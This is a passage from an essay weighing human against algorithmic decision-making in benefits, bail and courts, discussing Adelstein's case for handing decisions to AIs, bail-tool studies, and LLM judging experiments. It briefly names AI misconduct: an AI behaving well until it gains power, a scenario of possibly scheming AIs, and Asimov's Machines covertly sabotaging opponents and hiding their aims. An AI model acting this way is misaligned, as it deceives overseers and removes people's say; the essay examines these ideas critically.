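The human side of the comparison can also change. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of Coglianese and Lai's argument, mentions that the US tax service had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and was seeking to hire up to 10,000 people to deal with it. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to compare a new system with the status quo, but an agency that can hire also has the option of adding staff. They reply that training and supervising staff can be costly or ineffective,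 which is surely true of some agencies but not others.

Coglianese and Lai wrote that machine learning needs mathematically precise goals, and that a vague goal such as fairness lacks this precision. Language models have partly removed that requirement. The agency in the disability case simply told its language model to serve the regulation's purpose. However, the agency still needs a precise definition of "better" to test whether the model does this better than officials.

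### The case for handing over

Coglianese and Lai recommend deciding case by case. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The author is the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He claims three advantages for AIs:

- Virtue. A morally indifferent process of evolution produced human beings, whereas developers can aim at goodness directly. He sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could be.
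- Intelligence. The future will bring very hard decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop small groups from using new technology to threaten everyone.
- Speed. If technology advances very quickly, some of these decisions may have to come faster than any person can make them.

He wants AIs to reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. He thinks an AI that preserved today's values forever would be as frightening as an ancient society that had preserved its own.

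He also sets six conditions. There must be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden schemes. They must be good at philosophy and want to find moral truths. They must not lock in their current values. Their preferences must be stable and change only for good reasons. They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they make, which for most decisions means far more intelligent than people. Finally, they must have a record of good decisions with lower stakes, such as in running a company, followed by a period in which people make the important decisions mostly in consultation with them.

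An AI that met all six conditions would decide better than most politicians almost by definition, so the argument depends heavily on whether anyone could tell that an AI met them. Adelstein suggests that friendly behaviour, even when an AI could misbehave, could count as evidence. But an AI waiting for more power would have a reason to behave well until it got that power. He also mentions research that examines an AI's inner workings to find its motives, which would be better evidence if it worked. He suggests asking professional philosophers to assess an AI's philosophical ability, but he also expects a good AI to hold some moral views that people reject. When the AI says something the philosophers find monstrous, they will have to judge whether it understands the question better than they do or has made a mistake.

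People may hand decisions to AIs before they have evidence that the AIs are trustworthy. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. In one of its scenarios, people let AIs automate AI research and work within the military even though the evidence doesn't rule out that the AIs are scheming. If the AIs turn out to be trustworthy, people stay in control, but only by luck.

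The essay mostly compares people as they are with possible future machines. Adelstein asks whether we would prefer a very wise, superintelligent AI or "a random president" who consults one. He also describes three possible futures: one that follows the correct values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable values, and an unguided one. He guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, which makes the unguided future worth less than 1% of the best. He thinks handoff "done correctly" probably leads to one of the first two and continued human control to the unguided one, but he doesn't include human control done correctly as an option.

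He leaves it out because he doubts that people would follow an AI's unwelcome moral advice, since those who conclude that eating meat is wrong usually go on eating it. But then it is puzzling why they would give power to an AI that would act on that advice. Adelstein answers that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that an AI's competence would be a strong incentive. The comparison seems weak to me as an explanation of why people would choose to give up power, because they leave the world to their descendants by dying.

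### Means and ends

Much of the disagreement about handing decisions to machines concerns which part of a decision the machine would make. A legislature might choose the ends, such as supporting people who cannot manage daily life, and leave a machine to find the means. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes American administrative law as a model. Congress creates agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose, so it must give each one an "intelligible principle" and be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies must also give their true reasons, which courts can check even when judges cannot assess the technical merits. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, and thinks people might need to design certain rules themselves, such as those for autonomous AI in the military, or closely direct the work.

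These limits can be loose in practice. Coglianese and Lai note that the Supreme Court has accepted goals as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A legislature that sets only a goal like this has delegated most of the choice of ends as well as the choice of means.

A technical setting can also contain a choice about ends. The scoring model pays a claim when its estimate is above 0.5. Suppose, generously, that the estimate *p* is the probability that the claimant is entitled to the money. Paying her is then wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing her is wrong with probability *p*. If a wrongful refusal is *r* times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should pay when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). A threshold of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so whoever set it made a choice about ends, perhaps without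 noticing. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.2. The claimant, whose estimate is 0.08, would get the benefit only if a wrongful refusal were more than 11.5 times as bad.

Adelstein's essay opens with a quotation from "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). The story shows how the task of choosing means can grow into choosing ends. Four Machines manage the world's economy under a law that forbids them to harm human beings. Small errors appear, such as a canal running two months late and a steel company producing too much. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief official, suspects an anti-Machine society of ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the errors on purpose, to ease the society's members out of influential jobs, because they have reasoned that losing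 the Machines would harm humanity most. She adds that they may be steering people towards a farming society, a caste system or anarchy, if that would be best, and that they won't say which.

People gave the Machines an end, the avoidance of harm, but left them to work out what harm was. When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." She says economic forces, climate and war had always determined that future. But people who cannot control the weather can still decide together how to prepare for it. Byerley is a poor model of human self-government, though, since he had planned to outlaw the society, dismiss its members and make job applicants swear that they didn't belong to it. The Machines only caused a few people to lose their positions. If Byerley's objection holds, it must rest on something other than how gently each side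 treats its opponents.

### One decision or a whole constitution

An agency that lets a language model decide disability claims can cancel the contract, and the legislature can change the benefit. Adelstein is concerned with a full handoff, which he thinks would eventually give AIs control of the legal system. AIs would then also choose who makes decisions. Even if a machine were better than officials at many tasks, it might be unwise to give it that power too. And someone who would never accept an AI constitution may have no good objection to an AI that decides benefit claims.

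Bentham's Bulldog blurs this difference when he calls representative democracy a form of handoff. Voters hand decisions to representatives, but they can replace those representatives at the next election. He does say that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, and he replies separately to the worry that handoff would disenfranchise people. Forethought's interview with him covers several political forms that handoff might take, including elected AI representatives and political rights for digital minds. An elected AI could hold office under the present constitution and later be voted out. But giving digital minds the vote could change the electorate permanently, since they might come to vastly outnumber people.

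### What hybrids leave undecided

Most real proposals mix people and machines, for example by having a person approve or supervise the machine's decisions. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) proposes a less familiar mixture, in which AI mediates between people who notice different kinds of error. In a benefits office, such a system might show two officials why one thinks a claimant is malingering and the other thinks she can't get through the day. The proposal is theoretical, but it shows that a machine can take part in a decision without replacing the official.

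A mixture still needs a rule for disagreements. Adelstein objects to giving people a veto over a wiser AI, and compares it to giving a chess novice a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. He is right about disagreements in general, because if two deciders each answer yes or no on the same claims, the one with more correct answers must be right in most of their disagreements. But an official can use her veto only when she knows something the model doesn't, whereas the novice knows nothing about the position that Carlsen doesn't. Suppose the model decides 900 claims out of 1,000 correctly, and she would decide only 800 correctly alone. She overrules it 40 times, each time because the claimant has told her something the model did not have. If she is right in 25 of those cases, she corrects 25 errors and introduces 15, so the total rises to 910.

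The analogy also assumes an agreed goal. In chess the goal is checkmate, but an official may have a different view of what a disability benefit is for from the one built into the model. Combining their judgements can hide this difference. Solove and Matsumi warn that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift to the automated part and away from the moral issues. An official who sees "0.08" on her screen may spend the interview checking the score and never ask whether a woman who needs five hours' rest after washing is the sort of person the benefit was meant to help.

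An agency might let an official veto a model's decisions to get better results, or because it believes claimants are owed a person's decision. The reason matters if the model improves until the official is right in only 15 of her 40 vetoes per thousand claims, and so spoils ten more decisions than she corrects. If the agency wanted better results, it should then remove the veto. If it believes claimants are owed a person's decision, it has to judge whether that is worth ten extra mistakes in every thousand claims.

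## Accuracy: whether people decide better than statistical tools

Whether an official's vetoes correct more decisions than they spoil is a factual question, and researchers have studied versions of it since the 1950s. The answer matters for a familiar prudential argument for human judgement:

1. Public decisions should be accurate.
2. Experienced people notice things that a statistical tool misses.
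3. So people should make the decisions, or at least be able to override the tool.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is obviously true in one sense, since an official who asks the disability claimant about her day learns about the rests she takes, which the scoring model doesn't take into account. But officials also notice things that don't matter, and can give too much weight to things that matter only a little. The argument works only if people who depart from a tool's answer usually improve on it.

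### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting people's behaviour, such as whether a parolee will stay out of jail. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which the expert and the formula had the same information, and the experts did not do better in any of them. He concluded that the literature strongly favoured statistical prediction, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an article about his work.

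Jack Sawyer's 1966 review found no evidence that experts did better than formulas, even when the experts had extra material, such as an interview. This helps answer the objection that giving both sides the same information is unfair to experts, whose advantage is supposed to be that they see more. Later reviews suggest that people are good at collecting information and much less good at combining it. If so, a benefits office should have an official interview the claimant and a formula weigh the answers, provided that the formula can take account of details such as the claimant's need to lie down.

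Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, even though leaving broken legs out of it was reasonable because they are so rare. The claimant's five-hour rests seem to be an exception of this kind. But an official who refuses her because she walked briskly into the interview will also think he has found such an exception.

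*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. This counts against premise 2, which requires experts to be more accurate. Formulas did substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so an agency with good staff might reasonably decide that a formula wasn't worth the trouble.

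In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues extended the comparison to American bail hearings and found that an algorithm could substantially outperform a judge working alone. But courts that use such algorithms still leave the decision to the judge, so the more practical question is whether a judge who can override the algorithm does better than the algorithm alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) addresses this question.

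### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail suits this research because the law gives judges a narrow aim. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges must release most defendants before trial while minimizing misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. The judge also gets a report with facts the tool doesn't use, such as whether the defendant is homeless or shows signs of mental illness.

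The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges went against the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

A judge may override the tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers, and such an override doesn't show how well she can spot risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

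That is hard to work out because some of those defendants were in jail, and nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date if released. An estimate is still possible because, within a given shift, it is more or less chance which judge a defendant gets, so the judges see similar people. If one judge releases everybody with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those people is a fair estimate of what would happen if any judge did the same.

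Where no judge released every defendant, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew the best-fitting line and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% if the court released all defendants, and 13.8% if it released only those the tool recommended releasing. They repeated this at other cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each judge's release rate.

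Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In the 2023 working paper, which has the same main result, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

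The misconduct rate among the people judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for releasing everybody. Taken at face value, this means that the people judges detained were *less* likely to misbehave than the people they let go. (Releasing everybody would still have led to more incidents in total, roughly 15 per hundred defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.)

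These judges had little chance to notice anything, though. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant a question. An official who spends an hour with the disability claimant has a much better chance of learning something useful. The study is strong evidence against letting people override a tool after a glance at the file, but weaker evidence about what they could do with more time.

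### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and their decisions were also fairer between races. So premise 2 is true of some people. To find out what distinguished these judges, Angelova and colleagues compared a "high-skill" group with the other judges. They defined this group loosely, including any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

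High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as other judges, and did so for defendants who looked much the same on the facts the tool used. They did not have detectably more years of experience, which weakens arguments for human judgement that rely on experience. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other background characteristic made a detectable difference.

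The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the tool didn't have. For each group of judges, the researchers built a model that used the tool's inputs to predict whom the group would release. High-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever else they took into account must have helped. The other judges did worse than their model and would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual habits.

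A survey of 28 of the judges gives some idea of what the extra facts were. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, while low-skill judges put more weight on demographic facts, especially race. Low-skill judges also overreacted to news. After a defendant on release in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

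A court might respond by letting only the good judges override the tool. Skill did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases. But even with hundreds of cases per judge, most individual estimates were too noisy to identify the good judges reliably, and a new judge has no record.

The court could also give the tool the facts that the best judges use, as the researchers suggest, and this would remove some of the judges' advantage. Even without those facts, a more sophisticated algorithm, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues developed, would have beaten about 95% of the judges. The case for letting the best judges override the tool therefore weakens as tools improve.

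### A trial in which the tool did worse

A randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a result more favourable to people. Court officials in the county decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash to go free before trial or can sign a bond instead. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in half of the hearings and decided without it in the other half. The tool scores people on their criminal history, current charge and age.

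Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted two kinds of error: demanding cash from someone who would have committed no new crime without it, and releasing on a signature someone who then committed one. Showing the tool's recommendation to the human decision-maker made no significant difference to either. Following the tool in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash demands than the human decision-maker made. The same was true of Llama 3, an early open language model that was given only the tool's inputs.

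The researchers couldn't observe every outcome either, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for the tool. The human was clearly better overall only if an unnecessary demand for cash was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the tool alone was never clearly better.

This result is compatible with the bail study in the other city, because the two tools differed in quality. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, suggests that the Dane County tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release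 rate fixed, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues took the tool's recommendations as they stood, and those were harsher than the human's decisions. A harsher cutoff produces more unnecessary demands for cash even if the tool ranks people well. Some of the human's advantage may therefore come from the county's choice of cutoff, which is easy to change.

Griffin and colleagues also found that bail decisions hardly affected what people did afterwards. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share allowed to sign a bond fell from 58% to 45% when the official could see the recommendation. Yet across all the hearings, 28% of people committed a new offence when the tool was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers estimate that the bail decision changes whether a person misbehaves for only about 5% of people. If that is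 right, even a perfect tool or judge could not have prevented much crime by setting bail more accurately.

### When an override helps

Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 200. If an official reverses 100 of its answers at random, she will correct about 20 errors and add about 80, raising the total to about 260. If she chooses well enough that 60 of the 100 answers were wrong, the total falls to 180.

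| Overrides | Errors repaired | Errors created | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 at random | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| 100, half of them right | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 100, 60 of them right | 60 | 40 | 180 |

If she makes *k* overrides and a share *h* of them are right, the number of errors changes by *k*(1 − 2*h*), so overrides reduce errors only when more than half of them are right. This is a demanding standard, because a random override is right only as often as the tool is wrong. If the tool errs in 20% of cases, she has to be more than two and a half times as good as chance at picking out its mistakes, and if it errs in 5% of cases, more than ten times as good. An override based on a broken leg easily meets this standard, but one based on a vague feeling that something is off about the claimant probably doesn't.

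The one-half rule, like the scoring model's 0.5 threshold, treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is instead four times as bad as a wrongful payment, overrides that turn refusals into payments do good overall when more than one in five are right, while overrides that turn payments into refusals have to be right more than four times in five. An agency that took this view could let its staff overrule the model freely in claimants' favour and ask for strong evidence before they overruled it against them.

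People don't seem to find it easy to combine their judgement with a tool's. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues identified 53 articles that compared the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them.

Part of the reason may be that officials have motives other than accuracy. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) explains that a bail judge's mistake becomes visible only if she releases someone who then misbehaves. Kentucky's judges already saw whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state legislature began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that such recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

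The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that they could now share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. If so, some of their earlier strictness came from caution about their own position rather than insight into the defendants. In a benefits office, the same caution could push officials towards approving claims or refusing them, since a refused claimant can appeal and an auditor can find a wrongful payment.

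### Whether the tools predict the right thing

A defender of human judgement can accept all these figures and reply that they measure the wrong thing. Bail research counts new arrests, but arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. The disability agency's scoring model has a worse problem, because it predicts whether officials would have paid. A perfect model would reproduce every past official's decision, including those of the official who thinks people like the claimant are malingering. An official who seems inaccurate may also be pursuing a legitimate aim that the measure leaves out. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where the decision-maker may weigh several aims.

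Hidden aims are unlikely to explain why the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Elsewhere the objection is often correct, but it is mostly a reason to build better tools. If the agency can say what it wants to predict, it can collect data on it, for example by having a panel thoroughly examine a sample of old claims and training the model on the panel's findings. The objection is a reason to prefer people only where nobody can state the aim precisely enough to measure it but officials can still recognise what serves it. Some public decisions may well be like this, but without a measure it is also hard to show that officials make them well.

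Another reply is that the data may reflect past injustice. If police have stopped young men in one district more readily than in another, those men will have longer records, and a tool that counts previous arrests will score them as riskier. This is a serious objection to such a tool but a weaker argument for judges, who read the same records and can add their own prejudices. After the arrests for violent crimes in unrelated cases, the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became 10 percentage points less likely to release non-white defendants, with no detectable change for white ones.

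*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed a risk tool more often. The most compliant judges also released more than three times as many defendants as the least compliant, with no difference in reoffending. A tool that inherits injustice can therefore still be less unjust than the people it advises. However, about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city studied produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, so inherited injustice is a reason to prefer people in some courtrooms. More often it is a reason to repair the tool or stop using arrest records.

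The strongest reply in favour of human decision-makers is that some public decisions don't predict anything. No later event will show whether a town was right to spend its money on a library instead of a swimming pool, or how generous a disability benefit ought to be. Even the claimant's case is only partly about prediction. A good enough model might predict better than an official whether she will need to lie down after washing tomorrow. But her case also depends on what the regulation means, such as whether someone who can do any one of ten tasks, but only three in a day, "cannot do" the other seven. An agency could measure how often officials agree on that question, but it has no outcome to check their answers against.

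The research from Meehl onwards therefore gives no reason to trust either statistical tools or officials with decisions of this sort. Premise 2 can't provide a reason to trust officials, because "seeing what the tool misses" was supposed to mean being right more often. Someone who wants a person to interpret the regulation needs a different argument, perhaps that people are better at working out a rule's purpose when its wording gives an absurd result.

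## Exceptions and mercy: whether cases need judgement that rules cannot supply

Aristotle gave the classic argument for letting a decision-maker depart from a rule's wording. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how an act can be just if it goes against the law. His answer is an account of equity, which means correcting a general rule in a case its makers did not foresee. The argument runs roughly as follows:

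1. All laws are general.
2. On some matters, no general statement is right in every case.
3. Lawmakers have to write something anyway, so they write for the usual case.
4. In an unusual case, the just decision is therefore the one the lawmakers would have made if they had known about it.

Aristotle thinks human affairs are too varied for general rules to fit them all, so he blames nobody when a rule fails to fit a case. He compares equity to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

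The disability claimant fits this argument well. If the drafters had known about her rests, they would probably have added a line for her. An official who ignores their wording and pays her is doing what they wanted.

Step 4 is easy to abuse, though. In the example, the drafters had not thought of her kind of case, but a real official would seldom know whether they had. They might have considered fatigue and left it out because officials can't check it, or because the budget was limited. An official who paid her would then be overruling them. Equity can also count against a claimant, which people who ask for more flexibility in the benefits office rarely consider. A man might fail four of the ten tasks on paper but have found a way round each of them. By Aristotle's reasoning, an official could refuse him although he meets the wording exactly.

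Legislatures can also repair a rule themselves. Britain's regulations for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, count a claimant as able to do something only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, in a reasonable time and repeatedly, meaning as often as she would reasonably need to. That would probably help the woman who has to lie down, but somebody still has to decide how often a person reasonably needs to wash.

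### Why follow a rule that gives the wrong answer?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepts that rules give wrong answers and defends them anyway. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs because they annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive, since it does nothing about other things that annoy customers just as much. The ten-task regulation has both faults, because under it the man who has found ways round his difficulties is paid and the woman who has to lie down is not.

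If officials could ignore a rule whenever following it would defeat its purpose, the rule would only be advice, because they would have to work out in every case what would serve that purpose.

So a defender of rules has to explain why anyone should follow one when it gives the wrong answer. One reason is predictability, since people can plan around a result they can work out for themselves. Equal treatment is a more popular reason, but Schauer is wary of it because a rule can treat people alike when they differ in the way that matters. The claimant's complaint is that she gets the same treatment as a healthy person who gives the same ten answers.

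Another reason is that lawmakers may not trust the people who would make the exceptions. Suppose a rule decides 9,900 of 10,000 claims correctly and gets the other 100, the true exceptions, wrong. Officials who may depart from the rule recognise 90 of those 100, but also wrongly see exceptions in 2% of the ordinary claims, which adds 198 mistakes. Total errors rise from 100 to 208, even though the officials seem good at their job. Because true exceptions are rare, even a low error rate on ordinary claims can produce more false exceptions than there are true ones.

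Schauer thinks officials can treat a rule as a strong presumption and set it aside when the reasons are especially powerful. If this made the officials in the example more cautious, so that they caught only 60 of the true exceptions but wrongly saw exceptions in just 20 ordinary claims, the total number of errors would fall to 60. A woman who cannot wash and cook on the same day seems likely to be among the exceptions they would still catch.

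### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can also write a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, instead of a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when somebody works out what the law requires. Drafters do most of this work in advance when they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves most of it to a judge or official, who does it afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply, which makes them worthwhile for situations that come up often.

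This account would explain why the disability regulation lists ten tasks but does not mention lying down. Benefit claims are common, but her condition is rare, and writing rules for every rare condition would take too long. Language models change the costs, because one model could apply a standard such as "cannot manage daily life" to a hundred thousand claimants at little expense. But it might not use the freedom that a standard gives, and researchers have begun to test this by giving language models the same cases as judges.

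### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 31 US federal judges considered an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The legal question was whether a commander who had supported an army that committed atrocities was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding his conviction, and others one that favoured reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

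The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges' rates of upholding the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times to GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began the study. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was the remorseful Croat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. A group of 91 law students showed the same pattern in an earlier study. However, GPT-4o upheld most of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal.

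Posner and Saran call this style formalism, deciding from legal materials alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality and policy, and many think they should. When the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy, it acknowledged the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. When they told it to reason like a realist, it produced policy arguments for the result the precedent already supported.

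This comparison may be flawed because the case file was too long for GPT-4o. It worked partly from summaries, which may have lost subtler details about the defendant. Some newer models that could read the whole file did respond to his character, but others didn't, and one of them was harsher on the remorseful man.

The second experiment used a more ordinary case. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. A woman had been severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court had set her damages for pain and similar harms at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The accident happened in one state, both friends lived in the other, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

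Thirteen of the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where a rule required them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The other 48 sat in South Dakota, where a standard told them to use the law of whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived, because the South Dakota precedents supported that reading.

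Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 as the decision-maker in *Silicon Formalism*. In all 200 runs, it gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct, while the judges gave that answer 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The older GPT-4.1 scored 50%, getting every case right under the standard and every case wrong under the rule. It seems to have applied the law of the friends' home state whatever the court told it to do, so a machine can be very consistent without following the law.

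The judges' 52% combines two different results. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 of the 13 judges (77%) were correct, but under the South Dakota standard only 22 of 48 (46%) were. The sample is too small to be confident that rules constrain judges more, but most of the supposed errors came under the standard, where it is less clear what counts as an error. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has a single right answer, since the legal materials allow a court to depart from the home state's law for several reasons. If they are right, some of the judges were using discretion that the law gave them, and GPT-5 was applying a standard as though it were a rule.

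### Mercy or mistake?

Even if Klerman and Spamann were right about the law, the judges may have had good reasons to depart from it. Posner and Saran suggest that many of the judges disliked a cap that would leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. With the figures in their appendix, we can sort the 29 departures by whom they helped.

| Law that applied | Judges who departed from it | What the woman received |
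|---|---:|---|
| Kansas (cap), under the rule | 2 of 5 | $750,000 instead of $250,000 |
| Kansas (cap), under the standard | 17 of 23 | $750,000 instead of $250,000 |
| Nebraska (no cap), under the rule | 1 of 8 | $250,000 instead of $750,000 |
| Nebraska (no cap), under the standard | 9 of 25 | $250,000 instead of $750,000 |

Nineteen departures gave her more than the law allowed, which fits the idea that judges wanted to do justice. Both judges who did this under the Wyoming rule did so openly, relying on a public policy exception.

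But in the other ten departures, the judges took away $500,000 that the law would have let her keep, so they can't have been trying to compensate her. In six of those ten cases the researchers had portrayed her as the more sympathetic of the two friends, so mercy towards the driver is not an obvious explanation either.

The standard concerns where people lived at the time of the accident, and the driver had moved since. Of the 26 judges who departed from the standard, 14 also mistakenly wrote as if his new home counted.

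Some of these judges may have wanted to help the woman and used whatever argument was available. The judges in the war crimes case, too, did not write down what seems to have influenced them. Nine of the 23 judges who should have applied the cap made the slip and lifted it, whereas five of the 25 who should have left her damages alone made the slip and capped them. This hints at motivated reasoning, but the difference could easily be chance. Correcting the slip and asking each judge to decide again could test this, because a judge who had simply misread the law would change her answer, while one who wanted full compensation would look for another argument.

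The leniency in the war crimes case is also hard to interpret. The defendant's remorse and his nationality varied together, so the judges may have been rewarding remorse or favouring a Croat over a Serb. Three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after writing reasons that seemed to support upholding it, which looks like carelessness. Remorse is normally a reason for a shorter sentence and has little to do with whether a commander must specifically direct his help towards a crime, although Posner and Saran note that a judge might have taken it as evidence of what the defendant intended.

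Posner thinks language models' resemblance to law students counts against the models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but that may be because students can't run a trial or question a witness. That doesn't mean students are worse at the narrower task of applying a precedent to a written file. The better bail judges did not differ from the rest in experience, so we can't assume that experience made these judges wiser.

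An agency could check its officials' exceptions in a similar way. If an official pays the disability claimant because of her rests, his supervisor can ask whether he would pay a rude man with the same rests, and whether he would be willing to write the reason in the file. If he says no to either, he was probably responding to something other than the purpose of the benefit.

### Whether a machine could make exceptions

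In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments on the tension between law and justice. Across about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people.

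This is awkward for the benefits agency, which told its language model to serve the regulation's purpose where the wording falls short. Following that instruction means balancing the wording against the purpose. A language model might instead have refused the claimant because she can do all ten tasks, or ignored the tasks and paid anyone with a sympathetic enough story.

The experiments also show that language models don't have to be formalist, since they dropped the rules as soon as someone told them to. But they couldn't judge how much weight to give each side. An agency could try to correct this by telling the model to depart from the wording only when a refusal would plainly defeat the purpose of the benefit, which would turn Schauer's presumption into an instruction. It could then test the model on old appeals. The three models that Katz and Zamir used date from 2024 and 2025, so their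 failure to strike a balance may be weak evidence about newer ones.

GPT-4o, an early model, has made exceptions of a sort, and was more open about them than the judges were. In the car accident case, it sometimes lifted the cap even though the South Dakota standard seemed to require applying it. In a third of these rulings it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap, and in one it argued that this fitted the aim of compensating the victim. None of the 17 judges who made the same departure mentioned the cap.

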